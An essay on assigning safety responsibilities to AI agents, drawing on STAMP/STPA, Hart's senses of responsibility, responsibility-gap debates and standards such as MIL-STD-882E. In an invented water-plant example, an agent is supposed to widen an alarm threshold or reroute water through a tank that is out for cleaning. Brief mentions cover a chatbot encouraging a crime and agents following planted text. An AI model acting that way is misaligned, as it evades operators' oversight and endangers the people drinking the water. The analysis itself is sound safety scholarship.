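# Assigning safety responsibilities to AI controllers that cannot be held accountable

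## What does it mean to give a controller a safety responsibility?

Safety engineers try to keep aircraft, chemical plants, railways and similar systems from killing people or causing other serious losses. Much of their work is deciding who or what must do which job. For example, a pilot decides when to brake, a relief valve opens above a certain pressure, and an inspector checks the valve every year. Engineers call these jobs safety responsibilities and have long assigned them to software as well as people. AI agents, which use a learned model to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each step, are now candidates too. A pilot or inspector who neglects the job can lose a licence, pay damages or go to prison, but none of these things can happen to a program.

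In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made safety responsibilities part of a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and the weakened wall bursts under pressure, throwing fragments that hit someone. On that view, engineers prevent accidents by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson objects that many modern accidents happen without any part failing.

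Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in their handbook for practitioners. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the landing legs. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody wrote it into the software's requirements, so the engines stopped about 40 metres above the surface even though the sensors and the code behaved as designed.

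STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold to prevent a hazard. For example, two aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. Something has to enforce each constraint, often a controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine. An accident happens when the enforcement is inadequate.

A thermostat has all the parts of the basic control loop. Its goal is a set temperature. It commands the heater to turn on, receives feedback from a sensor, and holds a process model consisting of the current temperature, the set temperature and perhaps a rule or two about how the room warms. According to Leveson, every controller needs such a model, whether in a program's variables or an operator's head, and accidents often happen when the model no longer matches the process. The lander's process model, for example, had the craft on the ground before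 it had landed.

Control loops form a hierarchy called the control structure. Air traffic controllers direct flight crews, crews direct the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the physical parts. Airlines, regulators, legislatures and courts are higher up. In a diagram of the control structure, each level has authority over the levels below it. Leveson and Thomas caution that a downward arrow means a channel for commands exists, without assuming that the level below will obey.

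### The aircraft braking example

Engineers apply STAMP to a new design through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas teach using the wheel brakes of an airliner. Engineers start by listing the losses that stakeholders will not accept, such as deaths or a wrecked aircraft. They then identify hazards, which are system states that would lead to one of those losses under worst-case conditions. In the airliner example, hazard H-4 is an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. To prevent it, someone or something must control how the aircraft slows down, speeds up and steers, so Leveson and Thomas divide the hazard into sub-hazards for these functions. Sub-hazard H-4.1 is too little deceleration on landing, in a rejected takeoff or while taxiing.

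Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. H-4.1 becomes SC-6.1, which requires the aircraft to slow down within a set number of seconds of landing or of a rejected takeoff, and at no less than a set rate. The handbook leaves both figures for the designers to fill in. Under SC-6.2, uneven braking must not make the aircraft leave the runway or taxiway or lose directional control. SC-6.3 forbids deceleration during takeoff after V1, the speed beyond which a crew should no longer abandon the takeoff.

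A constraint describes how the aircraft must behave, but not who must ensure that it does. The designers might rely on the crew alone or have a computer share the work. In the example, they add a computer, the Brake System Control Unit, and then assign responsibilities. Leveson and Thomas describe responsibilities as a refinement of the constraints that specifies what each entity must do so that together they enforce the constraints.

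| Part of the system | Responsibility | Constraint it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel brakes | R-1: slow the wheels on command from the computer or the crew | SC-6.1 |
| Brake computer | R-2: apply the brakes when the crew asks | SC-6.1 |
| Brake computer | R-3: pulse the brakes in a skid | SC-6.2 |
| Brake computer | R-4: brake automatically on landing or in a rejected takeoff | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-5: decide when the aircraft needs braking | SC-6.1, SC-6.3 |
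| Flight crew | R-6: choose automatic, normal or manual braking | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-7: set up the computer before braking | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-8: monitor the braking; if it malfunctions, disable the computer and brake by hand | SC-6.1, SC-6.2 |

Each responsibility determines what its holder must be able to command and sense. To pulse the brakes in a skid (R-3), the computer must detect the skid, so it needs wheel speeds. R-4 requires some sign that the aircraft has landed, such as a signal from switches that detect weight on the wheels. For R-8, the crew need a way to disarm the computer and a signal when it has a fault.

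The analysts then look for four ways each command could be dangerous: it is missing when it is needed; it is given when it should not be; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. Automatic braking during a normal takeoff is an example of the second. Leveson and Thomas apply the same check to the flight crew's command to switch the computer off, so they analyze the crew and the computer in the same way.

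The table gives a responsibility even to the wheel brakes, which are metal and hydraulics that nobody would hold accountable. Responsibility here means a duty attached to a position in the design, which philosophers call role responsibility. Engineers routinely assign software responsibilities in this sense. Leveson, for example, describes a chemical reactor in which cooling water must flow whenever a catalyst does. She writes that if the designers choose a program over a mechanical lock, they must assign the program the responsibility for enforcing this rule.

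In the braking example, the computer differs from the crew in having narrower duties. It has no part in deciding when to land or whether the landing is a good one. The crew pursue those wider goals and supervise the computer as one of several means of achieving them.

### Responsibility, authority and accountability

Leveson's advice to managers pairs responsibility with authority and accountability. Leveson and Thomas write that any effective management system must assign all three, and that a company that makes everyone responsible for safety ends up with nobody responsible. In her 2011 book, Leveson lists many safety duties for companies and notes that each assumes matching authority and accountability, as well as the feedback needed to carry it out. She makes the point most clearly in a tutorial on safety management systems, *Designing an Effective SMS* (Leveson, 2025), where she labels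 the controller in the familiar control loop "Responsibilities (Accountability)" and its commands "(Authority)". She asks organisations to define all three clearly at every level.

It is easy to give a machine authority. A brake computer has it as soon as its signals reach the hydraulics. Accountability is harder, because an accountable actor must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A brake computer can send a fault signal, and investigators can read its memory after a crash, but it cannot give reasons for its actions and has nothing to lose from a penalty. Yet Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that a controller "might be a human or automation". If a safety responsibility includes accountability, some of these controllers cannot fully hold one.

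This isn't really a contradiction, because the 2025 tutorial concerns management structures, whose controllers are people and departments. The 2011 book does call for responsibility, authority and accountability in each component when it discusses the safety of drinking water in Ontario, but the components it describes there are governments and local utilities. The natural way to reconcile the two usages is to hold someone higher up accountable for the machine, perhaps the manufacturer or the crew, who under R-8 must notice when the computer malfunctions. But then the machine is responsible for a task while someone else is accountable for it, and Leveson's guidance to managers assigns the two together.

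It is hard to tell from the theory how much safety is lost when responsibility is separated from accountability, because the theory offers support to both sides. Leveson and Thomas list the courts, insurance and individual self-interest as means of control, in the same passage as interlocks and maintenance procedures. Leveson illustrates self-interest with one explanation of the 2009 financial crisis, in which investment banks went public and the people taking risks no longer bore them personally, while the shareholders who did had little control over the risk-takers. If that explanation is right, exposure to consequences is itself a safety control, and a designer who replaces a person with a machine removes it.

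In the same book, Leveson praises a safety device that cannot be held accountable. A door shields a high-power electrical outlet, and the circuit runs through the door, so opening it cuts the power. She calls the design simple and foolproof. The threat of punishment would not make it safer, and punishment is probably not what she wants from accountability, since she regards blame as an enemy of safety. The door is trustworthy because it can do only one thing, and anyone can check that it does it. Leveson points out that replacing the door circuit with a sensor and a computer that issues a command to cut the power sharply increases the number of ways to fail. I take the lesson to be that the more completely designers can foresee what a controller will do, the less accountability it needs.

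### What an AI agent adds

The brake computer's designers named its commands in advance, and STPA's four-way check depends on having such a list. An AI agent may not have one. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes agents as software that processes data, makes decisions and initiates autonomous actions. Many agents run on large language models. The guide, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies for operators of power, water and similar plants, notes that engineers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input may produce different responses.

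*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with the machinery that older hazard analysis served well. That machinery was mostly deterministic, did not learn, and often pursued objectives that programmers had explicitly written. An AI controller may make its own decisions and pursue objectives that came out of its training. It can also cause a hazard while behaving exactly as its training shaped it. The Mars lander had a similar problem, but with an AI controller nobody can trace the hazard to a line missing from the requirements.

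An AI agent differs from the brake computer in degree. If a designer restricts the agent to two or three commands, the four-way check works much as it does for the brake computer. If the same agent has a general tool, such as a terminal on the plant's network, it can choose among actions that nobody listed in advance. Safety researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). One constraint in that paper requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. Meeting it means measuring those capabilities, and measuring them again whenever the model changes, which the braking example does not require.

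In an invented example, a town's water-treatment plant puts an AI agent in charge of its pumps and chlorine dosing. The hazard is water leaving the plant with chlorine outside safe limits. Too little leaves bacteria alive, and too much can harm the people who drink the water. The constraint is that chlorine in the water leaving the plant must stay within those limits. The agent is responsible for matching the dose to the flow and to the quality of the incoming water. A human operator on shift has the counterpart of R-8, which is to monitor the dosing, and to switch the agent off and dose by hand if it goes wrong. The plant's managers must keep the meters in working order and the shift staffed.

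The agent gets its feedback from a meter that measures the chlorine remaining in the treated water. Laboratory samples are more accurate but arrive much later. If the meter fouls and reads high, the agent's process model overestimates the chlorine, and the agent cuts the dose when the water needs more. A conventional program could make the same mistake. If its tools allowed it, the agent could also do things that no conventional dosing program would, such as widening an alarm threshold because the alarm keeps interrupting its work, or rerouting water through a tank that is out for cleaning. The operator has to catch such actions without knowing beforehand what to look for. Leveson expects AI to make this kind of supervision harder in process plants, where operators already struggle to keep track of what the automation is doing.

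The example goes beyond ordinary practice. CISA reports that operators typically use predictive models in the layers of a plant closest to the physical process, for tasks such as spotting failing equipment, while language models are mostly used in the business offices.

In May 2000, bacteria from farm runoff got into the water supply of Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. Leveson analyzed the case and found no physical failure. The utility's staff had run one well without a chlorinator, skipped chlorine measurements on most days and entered made-up readings in the logs. They drank the untreated water themselves because they thought it was safe. Her analysis also covers the province's environment ministry, which a laboratory had warned five times that year about bacteria in the samples. The ministry had accepted the utility's assurances by telephone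 without telling the local health office.

Three years after the outbreak, police arrested the utility's manager and his brother, the foreman. Leveson thinks blaming the two men explains little about why the accident happened. Still, they were responsible for chlorination, and the law could hold them accountable. If an AI agent took their place, the constraint and the duty would be the same, but no one could sue, fine or jail the agent, or strike it off a register. Does that make the water less safe, and if so, under what conditions should anyone give an AI agent such a responsibility at all?

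## In which senses can an AI agent be responsible?

Whether an AI agent can be responsible for the chlorine in a town's water depends on what "responsible" means. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the word's meanings with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints in full.

The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on his ship. He was drunk every night of the voyage, and he was responsible for the wreck. Some people thought he was insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He insisted that the winter storms were responsible. The courts disagreed and held him responsible for criminal negligence and for the lives and property lost.

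Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship to distinguish four senses of responsibility. Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a position, such as the captain's. Causal responsibility means having caused an outcome, as the captain's drinking caused the wreck, and a storm can have it too. Liability responsibility means that others may rightly punish or blame someone for a harm, or make them pay for it, so it has a legal and a moral form. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control one's own actions, which doctors said the captain had.

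The captain was responsible in all four senses, but someone can be responsible in one sense and not in another. In one of Johnson's examples, a driver who runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack causes a crash but doesn't deserve blame for it. In another, a company takes every possible care but still has to pay for a defect in its product, under the rule of strict liability. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts where Hart had four, and uses them to find the sources of disputes about responsibility.

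### Accountability, liability and sanctionability

Hart's four senses of responsibility do not include accountability, which Mark Bovens (2007) defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

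Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability because the possibility of a sanction separates being called to account from merely handing over information. Some scholars would leave consequences out. For Bovens, they can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can include rewards. If a water company published every command its AI agent issued but nobody in particular had the job of examining them, the company would be transparent but not accountable under his definition.

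Legal liability and accountability can each exist without the other. Bovens mentions ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal penalties but still get public agencies to put things right. Conversely, an insurer can pay a victim under strict liability without anyone having to explain what went wrong. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum similarly argued that liability starts from the victim's need for compensation, while accountability starts from what people did to cause the harm, so paying the victim doesn't settle who should answer for it.

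Sanctionability is the separate property of being open to penalties that matter to the one penalised. A pilot is sanctionable because losing a licence ends a career. If a firm puts its riskiest work into a subsidiary with no assets, the subsidiary is legally liable for its accidents but barely sanctionable, because a judgment against it costs it almost nothing.

The table applies these senses to a thermostat, the brake computer of an airliner, a pilot, a company and an AI agent.

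| Sense | Thermostat | Brake computer | Pilot | Company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Task only | Task only | Task and duty | Task and duty | Task only |
| Causal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal liability | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moral liability | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Capacity | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Accountability | No | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
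| Sanctionability | No | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The first row relies on a distinction within role responsibility from *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). A role can bring tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and on their account a machine can have only tasks. *What's my role?* (2024) applies the same idea to a self-driving car, whose driving system is responsible for the task of driving while it is switched on. A human pilot has the task of flying the aircraft and also owes the passengers a duty of care.

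Something can easily be causally responsible for an event, because Porter and colleagues require only that it be *a* cause. They suggest testing whether it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that were together sufficient to produce the event. A thermostat stuck in the "on" position passes this test when the room overheats, although nobody blames the thermostat.

According to Porter and colleagues, no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so an AI system cannot owe a legal duty or be liable for breaking one. In Britain in 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot encouraged him. Police later arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reports that the judge counted the chatbot's encouragement among the reasons for the crime. Krook thinks that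 a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The court could not convict the chatbot, even though it was causally responsible, because it was not a legal person.

### The disputed cells

It is disputed whether companies are moral agents, because it is unclear whether a company has a mind of its own. The law fines companies regardless. According to Porter and colleagues, most philosophers who write on the subject accept that institutions are moral agents. Porter and colleagues adopt a weak version of this view, in which a company's moral agency comes down to that of its members, so a company has capacity only because its people do.

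An AI agent has no members to lend it capacity. In *Responsibility without consciousness* (2015), Nicola Lacey describes Hart's condition as the ability to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the ability to direct one's own behaviour. A thermostat has neither ability. An agent that runs on a language model can restate a safety rule, work out that the rule applies to the case at hand and change its plan, but it is unclear whether this is grasping a consideration or only producing the right output. Philosophers who deny that AI systems are moral agents have pointed to the systems' lack of sentience, consciousness, understanding or reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues give a different reason, that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do.

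That reason is open to challenge, since philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can choose otherwise either. Johnson describes a school of thought that avoids the problem by holding that people call one another responsible to encourage good behavior through social pressure, a practice that can be justified without free will. If that is right, whether to call an AI agent responsible depends on whether the pressure would work on it.

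*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) offers a formal definition of responsibility, using causal models, that a designer could build into a system so that it tries to avoid responsibility for harm. This might make an agent more careful, but it doesn't follow that anyone could fairly blame the agent when it failed, just as a program that calculates guilt under the criminal code could not itself be guilty.

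An AI agent comes closer to being accountable than the brake computer does, because an investigator can question it and get answers in sentences. But a language model can compose a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in producing it, so the answer may not be an account of the agent's conduct. Bovens also says that the actor must feel obliged to come forward, which is hard to establish for a machine. As for consequences, the plant's managers can take away the agent's tools or replace it. Whether this is a sanction or just maintenance depends on whether anything matters to the agent, so the last cell is also disputed.

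### The responsibility gap

People have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for the harm it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that this no longer works for machines that learn, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and software agents. In his view, the manufacturer and the operator cannot, even in principle, predict what such a machine will do, so nobody can fairly hold them responsible for it. He concluded that society must either give these machines up, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

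The argument rests on three premises:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control the behaviour of a learning machine.
3. The machine cannot be responsible for itself.

If all three are true, some harms have no responsible party. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Neither the programmers nor the officer who sent the weapon out chose the target. Sparrow also defended the third premise, arguing that nobody can hold the weapon responsible because punishing it would require that it could suffer. He held that fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

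In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that when someone gets hurt in ordinary life, people want to find a culprit who deserves punishment. As robots cause more of the harm, that desire will often have no proper target. He thought this harder to remedy than a gap in compensation, and warned that people might punish someone who didn't deserve it. Compensation is simpler because an insurer can pay on someone else's behalf but can't take on their guilt.

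#### Does responsibility require control?

In many ordinary roles, people answer for results they don't fully control. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, points out that parents are responsible for seeing that their children get fed, and a ship's captain for getting everyone safely to port. In either role, trying isn't enough. Strict liability in law is based on the same idea.

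This reply defeats the first premise as a claim about roles and legal liability, but not as a claim about moral blame. Porter and colleagues make control and knowledge conditions of moral responsibility, so a person must have had a real choice not to cause the harm and must have been able to foresee it. Criminal law has similar conditions. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, writes that advanced legal systems make punishment for serious crimes depend on the offender's state of mind, and excuse people who were unconscious or mistaken about what their movements would do. There could therefore still be harms for which nobody is morally to blame, even if the law always made someone pay for the damage.

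#### Is nobody in control?

Long before language models existed, Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harms that computers cause. Many people work on any large system, so each can point to the others. Programmers speak of bugs as inevitable, which makes errors seem to be nobody's fault. Software companies claim ownership of their programs, but their licences disclaim responsibility for what the programs do. And people make the computer a scapegoat, as when a clerk says that the computer got it wrong and nobody asks further. Nissenbaum thought this last excuse comes easily partly because computers now do jobs that people used to do. If that's right, giving an AI agent a named position on a water plant's staff will make the excuse even easier.

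Porter and colleagues likewise warn that companies may use the complexity and independence of modern AI systems to avoid responsibility, and that talk of transferring moral duties to a machine helps them do it.

Matthias could reply that with a learning machine the excuse is sometimes true. How often it is true depends on what people are required to foresee. The managers of the water plant cannot predict that their agent will widen a particular alarm threshold on a particular night, but they can predict that an agent with access to the alarm settings might change them, and they decided to give it that access. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, the gap contains only harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. It should also narrow over time, because once an accident has been published, later operators have reason to expect that kind of harm.

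In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that organisations and laws cause responsibility gaps, as well as machine learning. Matthias was mostly concerned with what they call the culpability gap, in which nobody is to blame. They add a gap in moral accountability, where people cannot explain to one another what they did with a system's help, and a gap in public accountability, where they cannot explain it to the public. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, where people do not know about, or cannot carry out, their duty to prevent harm.

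Their remedy is to design the machine and the organisation around it together. The system should respond to the reasons of the people it serves, and at least one person in the chain should understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. Control is then partly something people build, which answers the second premise for systems whose owners do this design work. A careless owner can still create an avoidable gap.

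The active responsibility gap matters most for safety, because it arises before anyone gets hurt. If the operator at the water plant does not know she has to watch the alarm settings, the town is less safe whether or not a court later finds someone to blame.

#### If nobody is to blame, is nobody responsible?

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that the conclusion follows from the premises. He argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways and that this practice is flexible enough to cope with new technology. For example, a company may not deserve punishment for harm it could not have foreseen, but the victims can still demand that it explain and fix the design.

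Tigard's argument works well against the claim that society's whole framework of responsibility is breaking down. It works less well against Danaher's narrower worry about retribution, because victims may still want retribution after a full explanation and a repair.

Hart, whose senses of responsibility the whole debate uses, didn't think that desire was a good guide. He regarded the suffering of the guilty as a harm that only the good effects of punishment could justify, chiefly the prevention of further wrongdoing. More generally, Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in gaps to state exactly when one occurs and why it matters. He considers two reasons why gaps might matter, that they have bad consequences and that they make war unjust, and finds neither convincing.

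Only the worry about consequences bears on safety. Having nobody to blame for a harm may be frustrating, but it makes the water more dangerous only if the prospect of blame was keeping somebody careful.

#### The gap restated for AI agents

Krook considers each party to a crime that an AI agent commits while pursuing a lawful goal. The agent has no legal personhood and no criminal intent. Its developer could not predict what it would do. Its user gave the instructions but couldn't predict the result either, because the agent may make mistakes or follow text that an outsider planted. Krook also describes RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people for physical jobs, such as taking a photograph or delivering a drink. A person who accepts a job may not know that it is part of a crime.

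This widens Matthias's problem by adding many more contributors. But Krook also proposes a remedy in criminal law. He would impose strict liability on users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, create separate offences for people who deliberately get around an agent's safeguards, and make developers liable where the public comes to harm. Legislators could pass such laws without settling the philosophical questions about blame. The gap Krook describes is therefore largely a defect in current criminal law, whereas Matthias believed that no traditional idea of responsibility was adequate.

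### What this means for STAMP

One engineering vocabulary implies that it is incoherent to write "the AI agent is responsible for the chlorine dose" in a control structure. In *Z94.15*, a terminology standard from the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers, a responsibility begins when someone accepts an assignment, and accepting it makes them answerable to whoever assigned it. An agent can generate the words "I accept", but it cannot answer for the result in the way the definition requires. By this definition, the brake computer never had responsibilities either, so STAMP has misused the word from the start.

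Other engineers use "responsibility" as Leveson does. HL7, a body that writes standards for exchanging health data, defines a role as a set of responsibilities that an organisation, a person or an automated component may hold. A profession can use the term this way, provided nobody reads the other senses into it. Porter and colleagues explain why the other senses do not follow. A legal duty is necessary for liability but not sufficient, and a machine's task is not a legal duty. Liability can also fall on someone who did not do the job. For instance, an employer may have to pay when an employee injures a customer. A plant can therefore assign dosing to an agent while the company remains liable for the water.

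Allocating a duty to an AI agent is coherent. To judge whether a role suits its holder, Porter and colleagues ask whether it is clearly stated, appropriate to the setting, achievable with the holder's abilities and support, and free of conflict with the holder's other tasks. An AI agent's role of dosing chlorine could meet all four criteria. The role would not be achievable if the agent's only meter were unreliable, and it would conflict with another task if managers also rewarded the agent for saving chlorine. None of these criteria requires that the holder can be punished. They describe a well-designed job, and someone who thinks that fear of punishment makes people careful will want to add that requirement.

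The moral and legal duties still need a human or corporate holder. *What's my role?* mentions three ways in which role responsibilities go wrong: nobody holds them, two parties hold the same one, or the holder doesn't know they hold it. All three could happen at the water plant when the agent takes over from the foreman. For example, the managers might record the agent as responsible for chlorination and forget to say who now owes the town safe water. Ghanem (2026) similarly argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that in cybersecurity, machines can take over much of the checking of software, but current governance rules do not let people delegate accountability for it.

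Naming someone as responsible for an AI agent does not guarantee that they can control it. Porter and colleagues warn that the nearest human operator often gets the blame for failures that began elsewhere, so whoever holds the duty also needs the power to change how the agent works.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from other forms of control, such as direct orders, financial incentives and regulations, which fits STAMP well. A plant that replaces its foreman with an agent loses his accountability, but it can limit the agent in ways that nobody could have limited him. Whether the town is safer depends on how much his accountability contributed to safety, which in Walkerton was very little, and on how well the new limits work.

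## How do safety standards assign duties to software that cannot be blamed?

When software performs a safety-critical function, such as applying the brakes, safety standards assign the duties around that function to people and organisations. They must specify the function, build it with a set degree of care, have someone independent check it, and sign off on the remaining risk.

Holding makers accountable for what they make is an old idea. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes the Code of Hammurabi, written nearly 4,000 years ago, which required a builder to be put to death if a house he had built badly collapsed and killed its owner. Modern safety standards mostly leave penalties to courts and employers and focus on how the builder works.

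How people work matters especially for software, because software doesn't wear out. A valve may fail at random as it ages, and engineers can estimate how often from records of similar valves. A program fails when something triggers a mistake that somebody made in its specification, design or code, which engineers call a systematic fault. Every copy of the program contains the same fault, so a spare computer running that program doesn't protect against it. Engineers also can't use records of other programs to estimate how often this one will fail. Safety standards therefore require care in how people develop software, and require more of it where a failure would be worse.

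### Three civilian standards

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes IEC 61508 as the source of basic requirements for programmable safety equipment, which particular industries adapt. The standard, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), grades each safety function by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The report suggests that traffic lights could need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4.

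For random hardware failures, the safety integrity level (SIL) sets a maximum rate of dangerous failure. A function that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours at SIL 4, and less than once in 100,000 hours at SIL 1. For systematic faults, the level determines which methods developers should use. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has tables that rate each technique at each level, and one entry marks the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

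The company must name the people responsible for each phase and make sure they are competent. An assessor then judges whether the function is safe enough, and must be more independent of the developers at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). An independent colleague may assess a SIL 1 function, but a separate organisation must assess a SIL 4 function. In Bovens's terms, the assessor is a forum, because the developers must justify their work to someone who can refuse to pass it.

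ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, has four grades from ASIL A to ASIL D. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), for exposure, meaning how often drivers are in a situation where it matters (E1 to E4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The standard has a table for combining the ratings, but adding the three numbers gives the same result:

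- 10 is ASIL D
- 9 is ASIL C
- 8 is ASIL B
- 7 is ASIL A
- anything lower needs only ordinary quality management

If a fault could kill (S3) in a situation that drivers meet on almost every trip (E4), the software must meet ASIL D when fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm (C3). If 99% or more could avoid it (C1), ASIL B is enough. The fault and its worst outcome are the same in both cases, but the second grade is two levels lower because the engineers expect the driver to avoid the harm. The lower grade requires less care from the developers. Boeing relied on a similar expectation about pilots when it classified the hazards of MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX.

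ISO 26262 also assigns safety work to named people. A safety manager plans and coordinates the work, and others carry out "confirmation measures": reviews of the main documents, an audit of the process and an overall assessment. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the department that developed the product, with separate management and no part in the decision to release it.

Airliner software has to satisfy DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011. Its levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check 30 of them. Level D has 26 objectives, two of which need an independent check, and Level E has no objectives.

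### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

*System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, grades software partly by how far it acts without people, which makes its method the most useful one for an AI agent. It starts with the severity of a possible accident. The top grade, catastrophic, covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $10 million. The lower grades are critical, marginal and negligible.

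For most hazards, engineers combine severity and probability to assign a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. The Department of Defense rejects this method for software on its own because it considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Instead of probability, engineers use the software's degree of control over the hardware, which they grade in five software control categories.

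| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention before an accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
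| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information |

A matrix combines the category with the severity to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
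| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets how much work the developers must do. At index 1 they analyse the requirements, the architecture, the design and the code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 drops the analysis of the design as well. Index 4 calls only for safety testing. At index 5 the work ends once safety engineers agree that the software has no bearing on safety. An index of 1 means that a design needs the most scrutiny, not that it is unacceptable.

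A contractor takes on these duties through its contract. If the contract calls for the standard without naming tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements apply. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, 2018) warns that a contract which leaves out the safety tasks will probably lead to an inadequate safety programme. It allows the two sides to adapt the required work if both approve the changes.

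A contract can require a system safety plan, in which the contractor must identify the responsibility and authority of each person and unit for every safety requirement, summarise the qualifications of the key people, and explain how it will notify the government before replacing any of them. Leveson wants responsibility, authority and accountability assigned together, and the plan covers the first two. Accountability comes in mainly when someone has to sign for the risk.

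### Who signs for the remaining risk

Before the military exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, an official must formally accept the risk. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, assigns this duty according to the level of risk. The program manager accepts low and medium risks. Serious risks go to an official at the level of the program executive officer, who typically oversees several programmes. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a whole service such as the Army, or to that official's counterpart for the entire department.

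MIL-STD-882E also requires a representative of the users to formally agree when an official accepts a serious or high risk. The representative comes from a command that speaks for the users or, before the system enters service, from the command responsible for the people exposed to the risk. The representative must hold a rank equivalent to the official's, which makes it harder for the official to dismiss objections.

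The ladder also covers work that developers skip. If the tasks for an index 1 function are incomplete, the program manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, then document a choice between paying for the missing work and preparing a formal case for accepting the high risk. Under the 2020 instruction, that case goes to the acquisition executive. The risk counts as serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. A named official is therefore responsible for the decision about missing work, and the more dangerous the software, the more senior the official. Some users of the standard are stricter, such as AEDC, an Air Force test centre, which treats serious software risk as high.

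A signature identifies who accepted the risk. The program's hazard records must include every acceptance, and the government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the system. If accident reports or user feedback later reveal a higher risk, someone must accept the revised risk. But the standard only partly makes officials accountable in Bovens's full sense, because an inquiry can question them afterwards but any consequences have to come from superiors or courts.

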